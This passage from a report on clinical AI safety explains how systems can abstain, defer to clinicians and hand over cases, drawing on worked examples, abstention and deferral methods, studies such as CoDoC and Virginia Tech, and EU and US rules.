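A vendor can set and test limits on input quality, patient population and confidence before selling the product. The hospital sets limits on authority to act. Limits on responders and infrastructure depend on local conditions that change by the minute, so a product with excellent built-in limits may still not check whether anyone is available to help.

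Each extra check also stops some cases needlessly. If six checks each wrongly stop 2% of cases, and their errors are independent, the system will wrongly stop about 11% of cases (1 − 0.98⁶). Staff then have to handle those cases themselves.

### Four test cases

If a patient moves during a chest X-ray and the image blurs, software that classifies images will usually return an answer anyway, and may give a high probability that the lungs are normal. A separate quality check therefore has to run before the classifier. If the image fails, the software should withhold its reading and prompt the radiographer to repeat the X-ray or send it to a radiologist. The screen must show "not read", because a doctor may take an empty results box to mean that the software found nothing abnormal.

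The definition fits this case easily, but the boundary adds work for staff. If a hospital takes 200 chest X-rays a day and the check rejects 5% of them, staff have ten more images a day to repeat or read. Very sick patients often cannot stand or hold their breath, so the software will probably abstain most often on people who need a quick answer.

Suppose an early-warning model cleared for adults receives a 15-year-old girl's vital signs. Its manual limits use to patients aged 18 and over, but the software will score her as it would an adult unless it checks her date of birth. With a population boundary, it produces no score and directs staff to a chart designed for children. Staff should not fall back on NEWS, which is also not meant for under-16s.

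An age limit of 18 marks where the evidence ends. Physiology doesn't change abruptly at that age, so the model may start to fail some way from the limit, and a paediatrician could reasonably ask to see the score. The check also needs a rule for missing data, since an unconscious patient may arrive without a known age. Treating "unknown" as outside the boundary is cautious, but it means the tool can't be used for some of the sickest patients.

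Age is also only one way a patient can differ from those in the tests. *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* (Safavi-Naini, Meftah and colleagues, 2026) describes a clinical AI system's competence along eight dimensions, including the patient's condition, the phase of care, the setting, the task and the system's authority. The paper argues that success at one combination of these is minimal evidence of success at another, and cites analyses in which fewer than 6% of radiology models kept their original performance on outside data.

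The eight dimensions are more useful as a checklist of differences to consider before assuming that a published result applies than as a set of combinations to test. They produce billions of combinations, which nobody can test in full, so taking the argument literally would make boundaries impossible to write. But the argument is theoretical, and some combinations are obviously closer than others. If a model works on one general medical ward, that is probably some evidence about how it would perform on the ward next door.

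A hospital's AI assistant drafts replies to patients' messages, and a clinician approves each one before it goes out. At 4 a.m., four hours before any clinician starts work, a woman writes that her calf has hurt since her knee operation. The assistant drafts a reply that attributes the pain to bruising, and it rates the reply 98% likely to be correct.

The case is within the confidence boundary but outside the responder boundary. The assistant must not send its draft, and it cannot hand over the case because no clinician is available. It needs a fallback, such as a message the hospital's doctors wrote in advance, warning the patient that calf pain after surgery can mean a blood clot and telling her where to be seen now.

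Whether an answer with a 98% chance of being right is better than none depends on the harm a wrong answer could do. Among 500 such messages a year, ten replies would be wrong. Wrong replies about when to shower would do little harm, so the hospital could let the assistant answer those questions alone, but a wrong reply about a possible clot could kill a patient. The 98% figure is also only as reliable as the method used to estimate it.

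Software on a hospital server adjusts a pump that is giving a patient noradrenaline, a drug that raises dangerously low blood pressure. If the network fails and the pump stops, the patient's blood pressure may collapse within minutes.

The specification needs to treat adjusting the dose and delivering the drug as separate tasks. Otherwise, "must not continue its task alone" seems to require the pump to stop delivering the drug. With the tasks separated, the software must stop adjusting the dose, but the pump keeps delivering the drug until a nurse takes over. What the pump should do in the meantime depends on the drug.

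| Drug | If the pump stops | If the pump keeps its last rate | Plausible safe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noradrenaline | Blood pressure can collapse within minutes | Pressure may climb too high if the patient is recovering | Keep the last rate until a nurse arrives |
| Insulin | Blood sugar rises, usually over hours | Blood sugar may fall dangerously low | Keep the last rate briefly, then stop if nobody has measured the patient's blood sugar |
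| Morphine | Pain returns | Breathing may slow or stop | Stop, and call a nurse |

These entries are examples, and a hospital's pharmacists and intensive care doctors would have to set the real ones for each patient group. The check must also keep working during the failure it is meant to detect. A server that has lost its connection cannot switch the pump to its safe state, so the pump itself has to detect the lost connection and sound an alarm at the bedside.

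Infusion pumps in ordinary use already have simpler limits. *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units* describes drug libraries in which a hospital stores safe dose ranges, and software that warns staff when they program a dose outside them. These limits are stated and checkable, but they apply to what a person has typed, and a warning that the nurse can dismiss does not block the dose.

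### The York study of autonomous infusion pumps

A University of York project, described in *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)*, looked at this problem before such pumps were in routine use. The researchers, who included Mark Sujan, studied the whole clinical system of an intensive care unit instead of the pump alone. They drew up four scenarios with different degrees of automation and used them to explore what people thought about risk, handover and accident investigation.

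They then analysed the work with three methods. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which Hollnagel devised, maps the activities in a job and how ordinary variation in one affects the others. The Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach lists the mistakes a person could make at each step of a task. The third was NHS Digital's SMART approach to assessing safety. Using all three makes sense when a task involves both a nurse and a pump, because a list of individual mistakes would miss problems that arise even when the nurse and the pump each work correctly.

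The project's recommendations focus on how staff and machines interact. It told developers to design for handover, for variation in how people perform, and for situation awareness, meaning that clinicians know what is happening and what is likely to happen next. An insulin pump that is losing control of a patient's blood sugar shows why handover is hard to design. If the pump alerts a nurse at the first unusual reading, many of the alerts will be false alarms. If it alerts her only when the problem is certain, the patient may already be unconscious when she arrives. She also needs to know what the pump has done so far, because a normal reading after four dose increases means something quite different from a normal reading after none.

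The pump can lack information too. If a doctor gives a steroid, which raises blood sugar, and doesn't record it until an hour later, the pump detects the rise but has no record of the cause. *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology* (Mamdani, Walker and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 9% to 15% of American hospitals have connected their pumps to electronic records, so in most American hospitals even a prompt entry would not reach the pump.

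The University of York project also recommended training that maintains clinicians' core skills, since a nurse who seldom adjusts insulin by hand will be out of practice when the pump fails. It recommended that hazard analysis cover the whole clinical pathway and suggested that hospitals consider creating specialist AI roles.

The study identified hazards by analysing scenarios and work in intensive care. It did not test an autonomous pump on patients, so it cannot show how often these hazards would cause harm. Seven years after the project's first papers, Mamdani and colleagues still described AI in smart pumps as theoretical.

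### The parts of a usable boundary

A typical limit in manuals is "If the connection is unreliable, staff should be informed." This doesn't specify how unreliable the connection must be, who should be informed, or what the pump does until they arrive. A usable boundary has seven parts, shown here for the noradrenaline pump with invented values.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Measured quantity | Time since the pump last received a valid message from the server |
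| Trigger value | 30 seconds |
| Action | The pump refuses new instructions from the server and sounds its bedside alarm |
| Safe state | The infusion continues at its last rate, below a maximum that the nurse has set |
| Named receiver | The nurse assigned to that bed |
| Deadline | At the bedside within three minutes |
| If nobody answers | After three minutes, a separate wired line rings the nurse in charge, who must go or send someone |

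The trigger value is a compromise. If the unit's network often drops for ten seconds, a five-second trigger would call nurses constantly, and they would learn to ignore the alarm. A 30-second trigger avoids those calls but leaves half a minute in which nothing adjusts the dose.

The deadline should depend on how long the patient can tolerate going without an adjustment. If that is five minutes, a ten-minute deadline is too long, even if it suits the staff rota. A hospital that cannot meet the clinical deadline on a unit at a particular hour should not run the system there at that hour.

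A "named receiver" is a role that one identifiable person fills on each shift. "The clinical team" is too broad, because each member may assume that someone else has responded. The escalation chain also has to end with someone who is likely to be free, but in many plans an unanswered call goes to the same doctor under a different title.

### A specification for a night-time ward assistant

The 28-bed ward with the unanswered alert could use an assistant with the following specification. All the values are invented.

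*Task.* From 21:00 to 07:30, the assistant scores adult patients for deterioration, alerts nurses and drafts requests to the doctor on call. It does not prescribe, order tests, or make observations less frequent.

*Fallback.* Nurses score patients by hand and telephone the doctor. Blank charts and a printed list of telephone numbers are at the nurses' station.

| Boundary | Measured quantity and trigger | Action and safe state | Receiver and deadline | If nobody answers |
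|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input quality | A patient's observations are more than an hour overdue, or a vital sign is missing | Replace the score with "no current score" and the time of the last one | The patient's nurse takes observations within 30 minutes | Message the nurse in charge, then ring the site manager after 15 more minutes |
| Patient population | The patient is under 18 or pregnant, or the record gives no age | Give no score, and name the correct chart | The nurse in charge confirms the chart within 30 minutes of arrival | Ring the site manager |
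| Confidence | The range of likely risk includes the 10% alert threshold | Show "uncertain", and keep the patient on the list for review | The patient's nurse examines the patient within 30 minutes | Treat it as an urgent alert |
| Authority to act | The next step needs a prescription, a test order or a decision about resuscitation | Save a draft marked "not sent as an order" | The doctor on call replies within 30 minutes | Ring the registrar, then the consultant at home |
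| Availability of a responder | Nobody has accepted an urgent alert within 10 minutes | Mark the alert "nobody has accepted", and keep it at the top of every screen | The site manager accepts it by telephone within 5 minutes and sends someone | Ring the consultant at home |
| Infrastructure | The ward's tablet has received no data for 5 minutes | The tablet hides all scores and sounds its own alarm | The nurse in charge starts the fallback within 10 minutes | The switchboard, which monitors the tablet over a separate line, rings the site manager |

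If several boundaries apply to one patient, the shortest deadline applies. If three or more patients have overdue observations at once, the assistant sends one message to the site manager instead of separate messages to the nurses. Observations usually fall behind because nurses are busy, so without this rule the input-quality boundary would create the most extra work when the ward was busiest.

On the night of the missed alert, the assistant would have raised the alert for bed 14 at 02:40 and telephoned the site manager at 02:50. If she had accepted at 02:52 and borrowed a nurse from the surgical floor, the nurse might have reached the patient at about 03:05. In the original story, the alert was still unread at 03:30. The last step goes to a consultant at home because the doctor on call was already at a cardiac arrest, and the hospital's emergency team would probably have been at the arrest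 too.

The hospital also has to count the work that the boundaries create. Suppose a silent trial predicts six overdue sets of observations and three uncertain scores on an average night. At ten minutes each, they would take 90 minutes, or 7% of the 21 hours that two nurses work between them. If the developer widened the definition of "uncertain" to cover 12 patients instead of three, the total would double to three hours. That may be worthwhile, but the ward sister should know about the extra work before the change.

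Staff should then test every row of the specification on the ward. They can unplug the network, enter a patient without an age, and leave a practice alert unanswered at 3 a.m. to see whether the consultant's telephone rings. The specification also needs an owner and a review date, because the right values may change.

### What the rules require in December 2026

Most current rules on AI limits require developers to tell users where a system may fail, but don't require anyone to make sure the system stops there. For example, the manual for the adult early-warning model states the age limit, but the software can still score the 15-year-old.

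The European Union's AI Act sets disclosure and human oversight duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires providers to supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, and the known or foreseeable circumstances in which it may endanger health. Article 14 requires them to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override its output, and halt it in a safe state with a button or similar means.

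Article 14 comes closer to enforcement, but it only makes a stop possible and does not specify when the system must stop. It relies on a person to notice the problem and press the button. On the invented ward, a stop button at the nurses' station would have made no difference. Article 26 also requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with suitable competence, training, authority and support, but it sets no staffing level or response time.

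None of these duties applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus, a regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency triage of patients. For AI in products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. A system already on the market by the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems meant for public authorities are treated separately. A hospital could therefore use an older product for years without these duties ever applying to it.

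The duties for medical devices may also change before they take effect. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* explains that the Omnibus limits some of the Act's requirements where device law already protects people at least as well, and that the European Commission must settle the details by 2 August 2027. Device law applies now, and it requires manufacturers to try safe design first, then protective measures such as alarms, and only then warnings to users. A built-in age check is therefore preferable to a warning in the manual.

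In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reissued its nonbinding guidance on decision support software on 29 January 2026. The guidance explains which software falls outside the legal definition of a medical device. According to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript, software can avoid regulation as a device only if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis of its recommendations. The FDA recommends meeting that condition by stating the intended patients, the data the software needs and its results in validation studies. The output should also flag missing or corrupted data.

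All of that is disclosure, and software could show "blood count missing" beside a sepsis score and still show the score. But the FDA does not consider disclosure enough for critical, time-sensitive decisions, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation. Software for these decisions fails the condition and remains a device. The guidance gives the example of software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours. The agency adds that people rely more on automated advice in urgent situations. This reasoning is a good argument for enforced limits on an overnight ward, where a nurse may have no time to read a warning. However, the test depends on the urgency of the decision, not on how many nurses a hospital has on duty.

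The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published voluntary guidance on the responsible use of AI in September 2025 together with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems, technology companies and other organisations. The guidance recommends that hospitals set up governance for AI, monitor the quality of their tools, assess risks and bias, report safety events confidentially and train staff. Nurses can learn in training where a tool is weak, and monitoring may reveal an unknown limit, but neither makes the software stop when it reaches one of these limits.

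A hospital that wants enforced limits will therefore have to ask for them when it buys a system. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) advises hospitals to request a product's known failure modes and the patient groups in which it is less accurate. For each failure mode or patient group, the purchase contract could specify the condition that stops the software and require the vendor to build that stop. The hospital would name who responds when the software stops.

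## How an AI system can recognise that it should not decide

Software can look up a patient's age in the record, but it has to estimate whether its next answer will be wrong. A confidence boundary depends on this estimate, which developers can base on the model's own output, on how unusual the patient's data are, or on how well clinicians have done with similar cases.

### Chow's rule for abstention

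In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition system should refuse to answer. Give a right answer a cost of 0, a wrong answer a cost of 1 and an abstention a cost of *d*. If the system's most probable answer has probability *p*, the expected cost of giving it is 1 − *p*, so the rule is:

abstain if 1 − p > d

If an abstention causes a tenth as much harm as an error, the system should answer only when its answer is estimated to be at least 90% likely to be correct. No other rule leads to less harm on average if these estimates are calibrated, meaning that answers rated 90% likely to be correct are correct 90% of the time.

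Medical errors seldom all do the same harm, so the rule compares the expected harm of each option. Suppose X-ray software puts the chance of pneumonia at 4%. The hospital counts a missed pneumonia as 50 units of harm, a false alarm as 1 and an extra reading by a radiologist as 0.5. The expected harm is 0.04 × 50 = 2 for answering "no pneumonia", 0.96 × 1 = 0.96 for answering "pneumonia", and 0.5 for abstaining, which sends the X-ray to a radiologist. The software should abstain, even though it puts the chance that the patient does not have pneumonia at 96%.

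### Selective prediction: coverage against error

Many hospitals would struggle to put a price on an abstention but can say what error rate they would accept. Selective prediction starts from that error rate and uses two measures:

coverage = cases answered / all cases

selective error = wrong answers / cases answered

Requiring more confidence usually lowers both, as in this invented test on 1,000 X-rays.

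| Confidence required | X-rays answered | Wrong answers | Selective error | Left for staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 90 | 9% | 0 |
| 80% | 800 | 40 | 5% | 200 |
| 90% | 600 | 15 | 2.5% | 400 |
| 97% | 300 | 3 | 1% | 700 |

A hospital whose radiologists can read only 200 of these X-rays has to accept a 5% error rate on the rest, find more radiologists or take fewer X-rays.

The test supports a statistical guarantee, but a weaker one than the table suggests. Three errors in 300 answers give 95% confidence that the true error rate is below about 2.6%. This bound holds only if the developers fixed the threshold before they saw these X-rays and if future patients resemble the ones in the test.

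*Human–machine partnership with artificial intelligence for chest radiograph diagnosis* describes an early medical use. The software diagnosed pneumonia with confidence in over half of the test cases and passed the others to a group of radiologists who decided jointly. This combination was more accurate than either the radiologists or the software alone.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a list of possible answers instead of a single one, and its guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are not calibrated. The method has four steps.

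1. Collect *n* past patients whose true diagnosis is known and whose records the developers did not use in training.
2. Give each of them a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the true diagnosis.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest, and call the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, *q*. Here α (alpha) is the share of misses the hospital will accept.
4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis whose score is no higher than *q*.

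If the new patient comes from the same population as the past ones, then:

P(the list contains the true diagnosis) ≥ 1 − α

With 99 past patients and an α of 10%, *q* is the 90th score. If *q* is 0.80, the list includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 20%. Suppose the model gives a breathless patient a 55% probability of heart failure, 30% of pneumonia and 10% of a clot in the lung. The list contains heart failure and pneumonia, and the system defers to a doctor because there is more than one entry. The list omits the clot, which may be the most dangerous of the three to miss.

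The guarantee is also an average over all patients, so it may not hold for the cases the system decides alone. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 patients get a list with one diagnosis and the system decides those cases alone. If the longer lists for the other 400 always include the correct diagnosis, all 100 misses permitted by a 90% guarantee could fall among the 600. The system would then be wrong in 17% of the cases it decided, even though the guarantee still held. A hospital that uses conformal prediction for deferral should therefore measure the error rate among single-diagnosis lists separately.

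### Detecting unfamiliar patients

All three methods can fail when a patient is unlike those in the test, so a system also needs to check the input itself. One standard check is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a patient is from the average while allowing for measurements that usually rise and fall together. For two measurements, it is:

D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

Here *a* and *b* are the patient's distances from the two averages, in standard deviations, and *r* is the correlation between the measurements. Suppose the upper and lower blood pressure readings have a correlation of 0.8. A patient with both readings 1.5 standard deviations above average has a distance of 1.6. If the upper reading is 1.5 standard deviations above average and the lower is 1.5 below, which a leaking heart valve can cause, the distance is 4.7. Checking each reading separately would treat the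 two patients alike.

The developers choose the distance at which the system abstains. If 1% of past patients exceed it, a hospital that sees 200 similar patients a day can expect about two needless abstentions a day. The developers cannot similarly predict how many unfamiliar patients the check will catch, because nobody has data on every way a patient can be unfamiliar.

### Learning to defer

A system that abstains whenever it is unsure may send clinicians the very cases on which they do worse than the software. Learning to defer avoids this by also estimating how likely the clinician is to be right. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, set out the best rule for a team. The AI decides if it is more likely to be right than every available person, and otherwise the case goes to the person most likely to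 be right:

defer if the highest P(clinician is right) ≥ P(AI is right)

If the AI is 70% likely to be right about a rash and the best available doctor is 60% likely, the AI should decide, although under Chow's rule it might have abstained. Giving each case to whoever is most likely to be right produces the fewest errors possible when these probabilities are correct and clinicians can take every case sent to them. In practice, developers have to estimate the clinicians' accuracy from past cases with a known outcome. Alves and colleagues' method needs only one person's decision for each past case, whereas earlier methods for teams needed everyone's decision on every case.

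### CoDoC

The best-known medical system of this kind is CoDoC, which Google researchers published in its final form in 2023. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a separate program that reads only the confidence score from existing diagnostic software, so a hospital can add it to a commercial product without altering that product.

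CoDoC learns from past cases for which the score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis are all known. For each possible score *z*, it estimates what deferral would gain:

advantage(z) = λ × gain in sensitivity + (1 − λ) × gain in specificity

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the system flags, specificity is the share of people without it whom the system clears, and λ sets the relative weight of the two. CoDoC defers wherever the advantage is positive. It also smooths the estimates, because a few dozen cancers are too few to show exactly where deferral starts to help.

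The largest test used mammograms from 25,856 women screened at two English centres between 2012 and 2015. Biopsies confirmed breast cancer in 414 of the women within 39 months. In England, two people read each mammogram, and a third reader may settle disagreements.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two readers with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
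| CoDoC, set to catch more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set to raise fewer false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

The last setting also cut the average number of human readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. The abstract reports 25% fewer false positives, but the specificity figures imply a fall of about 20%, from 3.9% to 3.1% of women without cancer.

In an American dataset with different software, CoDoC matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7%, raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9% and needed 53% fewer human readings. That test set contained only about 30 women with cancer, so the sensitivity figures are imprecise.

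Dvijotham and colleagues applied CoDoC to five commercial tuberculosis systems that had read chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka, half of whom formed the test set. CoDoC raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points for three of the systems but did not help the two best. To find out why, the researchers trained CoDoC on the test set itself and let it defer in up to ten separate ranges of scores. It still barely improved those two systems. The limit therefore lay in the scores, which did not separate the cases that radiologists would get right from those they would get wrong. A hospital can run this check on its own past cases before it buys a deferral system.

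In all of these tests, each "deferred" case received the answer that readers had given years earlier, so in effect a reader was always available and deferral took no time. Google DeepMind (2023) described the medical setting as hypothetical when it announced the system. Clinicians who receive only the cases that software cannot settle may also read differently from clinicians who read every case.

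### Deferral since CoDoC, and language models

Later work has extended the approach to other images. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* (2025) describes a system that combines a model with radiologists to grade scarring of the liver. The model was better at grading early scarring, while radiologists were better at grading cirrhosis, the most advanced stage. The system reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 73.7% to 92.0%.

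*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* (2026) tested a different arrangement, in which the AI and a person each read a photograph of the back of the eye and an arbitrator settled disagreements. This took less human work than using two human readers, and accuracy was similar in selected settings. It saves less time than confidence-based deferral because a person still reads each image, but it can catch errors that the AI makes with complete confidence.

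Confidence is harder to estimate for language models because a written reply has no fixed list of possible answers. Developers can use the probabilities the model assigns to its words, ask the model to state its confidence, or generate the reply several times and measure how well the versions agree. Each measure can mislead. The word probabilities partly reflect phrasing, since the model splits probability between "bruising" and "a bruise" even though they mean the same thing. A stated confidence is also generated text, so it can be wrong too. Checking for agreement reveals errors that vary from one attempt to the next but misses those that recur.

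If the assistant tells the woman whose calf hurt after her knee operation that bruising is the cause in nine replies out of ten, the agreement is 90%, but all nine replies are equally dangerous because they leave out the possible clot. They may not contain a false sentence, since bruising is common after surgery. A hospital testing such an assistant should therefore have clinicians judge whole replies, including what is missing. It can then group the replies by confidence and check whether those rated 95% are safe 95% of the time.

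### Deferral when staff are limited

If one doctor is better than the AI and all her colleagues at everything, the basic learning-to-defer rule sends her every case. Alves and colleagues correct this by dividing up a whole batch of cases at once:

maximise the sum of P(right) over all cases

with each case going to one decision-maker, and no person receiving more than their limit

Suppose a specialist has time for one more case. On case A, the AI is 70% likely to be right and she is 95% likely. On case B, the figures are 94% and 99%. Her taking the case raises the chance of a correct decision by 25 percentage points on A but only 5 on B, so she should take A even if B arrived first.

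The researchers tested their method on synthetic applications for bank accounts, with nine simulated fraud analysts. It reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average and clearly beat an existing deferral method in five of six scenarios. The AI and the nine analysts each took roughly a tenth of the cases in every test, so the tests did not include a shift with most of the team absent. Hospital cases arrive one at a time, so holding them back to form a batch would add delay.

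Some developers train the AI together with the rule for deferring cases to staff, so that the AI specialises in the cases it will keep. Alves and colleagues warn that if staff are absent, the AI has to decide the cases on which its training made it weakest. They train the two parts separately to avoid this problem, which is directly relevant to hospitals.

None of these formulas includes the harm of waiting. The following hypothetical example does, using the waits from the earlier queueing table. In it, the AI errs in 7% of cases and a clinician in 3%. One point of harm equals one error per 100 patients, and each 10 minutes of delay adds one point.

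harm if the AI decides = 7

harm if it defers = 3 + wait in minutes / 10

With a 9-minute wait, deferral causes 3.9 points of harm and is clearly better than letting the AI decide. With a 48-minute wait, deferral causes 7.8 points, so the AI should decide. The two options cause equal harm at 40 minutes.

A system that followed this arithmetic would act alone more often when staff were short, which is when the fewest people are free to notice its mistakes. It would also hide the shortage, because once the wait passed 40 minutes, the AI would start to decide cases itself instead of passing them to staff, the queue would stop growing, and managers would see no reason to hire more staff.

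The AI's advantage over deferral at 48 minutes is only 0.8 points, so deferral would be better again if the AI's true error rate on a busy night were 8%. An error rate that high is plausible because the model needs observations that busy nurses often take late. Hurried clinicians also make more mistakes, so a hospital would have to measure error rates for both the AI and clinicians on busy shifts.

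The hospital has other options when eight cases arrive each hour and three clinicians handle them.

| Choice | Mean wait | Harm per patient | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI decides alone | None | 7.0 | Nobody checks the decision |
| Defer every case | 48 minutes | 7.8 | The wait is long |
| Add a fourth clinician | 6 minutes | 3.6 | The hospital has to find and pay one |
| Accept six cases an hour | 9 minutes | 3.9 for those accepted | Two patients an hour need care elsewhere |

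A fourth clinician nearly halves the harm compared with letting the AI decide. Accepting fewer cases helps only if another service can see the patients turned away.

A fixed limit on authority would bar the AI from deciding certain cases, however long the queue. In this example, the limit adds 0.8 points of harm per patient when the wait is 48 minutes, but 6.8 points when 8.5 cases an hour push the wait to 108 minutes. The limit therefore needs a fallback, such as a consultant on call. The extra harm seems worth accepting for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as a prescription or sending someone home, because the calculation relies on error rates that nobody knows precisely. For questions about when to shower, the AI's authority to decide can reasonably depend on the length of the queue.

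The AI should also weigh deferral for each case instead of relying on averages. If it is 20% likely to be wrong about a case, deferring is better until the wait reaches 170 minutes. On a busy night, it would decide the easiest cases itself and leave clinicians free for the hardest.

### Confident errors and shifts that detectors miss

Every method above can fail without warning. In the X-ray example, three wrong answers passed even the 97% threshold. A model's confidence in an answer is relative to the other answers it can give, so it can be high even for a patient unlike anyone in the training data.

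*Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, by Pias, Afrose and colleagues, describes a simple model that predicts death in intensive care from a weighted sum of measurements. The weight for temperature was negative, so a higher temperature lowered the predicted risk. With everything else equal, the model would assign a lower risk of death to a patient with a fever of 41.5°C than to one at 37°C, and it would predict survival with more confidence as the fever rose.

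Detectors of unfamiliar inputs have a different limitation, because they can find only differences that show in the measurements. Suppose a hospital starts giving many patients beta-blockers, which slow the heart. When one of them bleeds, his heart rate stays at 80 instead of rising to 120. Each of his readings is ordinary, so the detector does not flag him. The model underestimates his risk because the bleeding patients in its training data had fast heart rates.

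### The Virginia Tech study

According to Virginia Tech's 2025 press release *Machine learning models fail to detect key health deteriorations*, 66% of critical injuries would go unnoticed in hospitals that used current models. Pias and colleagues' experiment does not support a claim that broad.

The researchers trained several common types of model on public intensive care records to predict, from 48 hours of data, whether a patient would die in hospital. They did not test any product that hospitals use. They then made 177,507 artificial test cases, nearly all by changing one or more measurements to dangerous levels in the records of five survivors with healthy readings. Two doctors reviewed 18 of the cases, and the researchers labelled the rest from published normal ranges.

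| Model | Correct with one dangerous measurement | Correct with several |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 37.7% | 6.2% |
| LSTM, a neural network for sequences | 37.8% | 45.7% |
| Channel-wise LSTM, which first processes each measurement separately | 22.4% | 69.3% |

The 66% appears in the abstract, but the main text does not show how the researchers calculated it. The plain average of the six figures above is 63.5% missed.

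The labels are also open to question. The researchers counted each patient with lasting dangerous readings as a death, but many people with very high blood sugar survive, so a low predicted risk of death is not always a mistake. Some of the artificial patients, with six measurements at random dangerous levels, may not resemble anyone a hospital would admit.

The study is still good evidence that a model can be confidently wrong. The channel-wise model estimated a 1% risk of death for a patient who did not move in response to anything, and 58% for an otherwise identical patient who moved a little. It estimated the risk for very fast breathing at about 5%, far below the 22% needed for an alert. Training on extra examples of patients who died helped little. A transformer, a newer type of neural network, responded better overall but still missed very slow breathing and high fevers.

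The researchers did not add an abstention method to the models, so the results do not show how many of these errors such a method would have caught. A detector of unfamiliar inputs might have caught many, because the cases with several dangerous measurements were much further from the training data than ordinary test cases. But Pias and colleagues warn that a strict detector could send staff too many patients to review. They think language models could probably screen for obvious danger before another model makes its prediction, but they want researchers to measure the language models' trustworthiness first.

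They also suggest putting fixed medical rules ahead of the model, though rules for readings that change over time take a lot of work to write. A simple rule would send any patient who takes eight or fewer breaths a minute straight to a nurse. All three neural networks failed to recognise dangerously slow breathing, and this rule would catch it without estimating confidence.

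## Handover: whether a person can take over in time

Handover is the transfer of a case from an AI system to a person, and it is complete only when that person has taken the case on. A rule that sends a patient with dangerously slow breathing to a nurse only starts the handover. Until the nurse takes on the case, the work that the software has stopped doing may go undone.

Alerts, overrides and shutdowns can look like handovers in a hospital's records, but they leave different people in charge.

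| Event | What happens | Who does the task afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | A message reaches a person's screen or phone | The system, or nobody, until someone responds |
| Override | A person rejects or changes one of the system's decisions | The system, which goes on to the next decision |
| Shutdown | The software stops | Nobody, unless the hospital has arranged a fallback |
| Handover | A named person accepts the case and continues the work | That person |

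*Finishing the Task Is Not Enough* (Bai, Ding and Taylor, 2026) lists what an AI agent's handover needs: a specific recipient, a specific request, the evidence behind it, a continuing duty for the agent, and an acknowledgement. Designers can easily forget the continuing duty. For example, an agent that has called a doctor can still track the patient's oxygen level until the doctor arrives.

A handover succeeds only if the person finishes in time:

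time to notice + time to reach the patient + time to understand + time to act < time until harm

A faster responder shortens the time needed to take over. The time available depends on the illness and on how long the software waits before alerting someone.

### Automation that conceals a problem

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this difficulty in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to an operator, including taking over when the automation fails. The operator therefore takes control at the hardest moment, with little recent practice. Bainbridge also pointed out that an automatic controller can hide a fault by correcting for it, so nobody sees a trend until the controller can correct no further. In Woods's decompensation, performance likewise stays steady until the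 reserve is gone.

In a hypothetical case, software adjusts a noradrenaline pump to hold a patient's mean blood pressure at 65. At 02:00 the patient starts to bleed internally, and the software raises the dose to compensate.

| Time | Dose (mL per hour) | Mean blood pressure (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | 5 | 65 |
| 02:25 | 10 | 65 |
| 03:15 | 20, the maximum | 65 |
| 03:20 | 20 | 60 |
| 03:25 | 20 | 55, where harm begins |

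The nurse needs 13 minutes: one to notice the alarm, three to reach the bed, five to work out what is wrong and four to act. She has only five minutes if the alarm sounds when the pressure falls to 60, but an hour if it sounds when the dose has doubled.

By 02:25, a nurse adjusting the drug by hand would have raised the dose five times, which would have warned her that something was wrong. When software makes the adjustments, she loses that warning unless the screen shows how much the software has raised the dose. As with the insulin pump, an earlier alarm also means more false alarms. If the alarm sounds whenever a dose doubles, and this happens to six patients a night, only one of whom is bleeding, the nurse makes five needless visits.

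Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because gradual failure is hard to spot. Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi (2025), in *Human Resilience in the AI Era*, recommend "graceful degradation", a controlled move towards safer operation when confidence falls or something unusual appears. The two recommendations are compatible if the system announces each step. For example, a pump could stop raising the dose at 10, alert the nurse that it has stopped, and let her decide whether to go further.

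### The argument for a human in the loop

Developers and hospitals often answer worries about clinical AI by pointing to the clinician who supervises it. The argument that this person makes the system safe needs five premises:

1. The person notices that something is wrong.
2. The person has time to respond.
3. The person has the information to decide what to do.
4. The person still has the skill to do the task.
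5. The person has the authority to stop or overrule the system.

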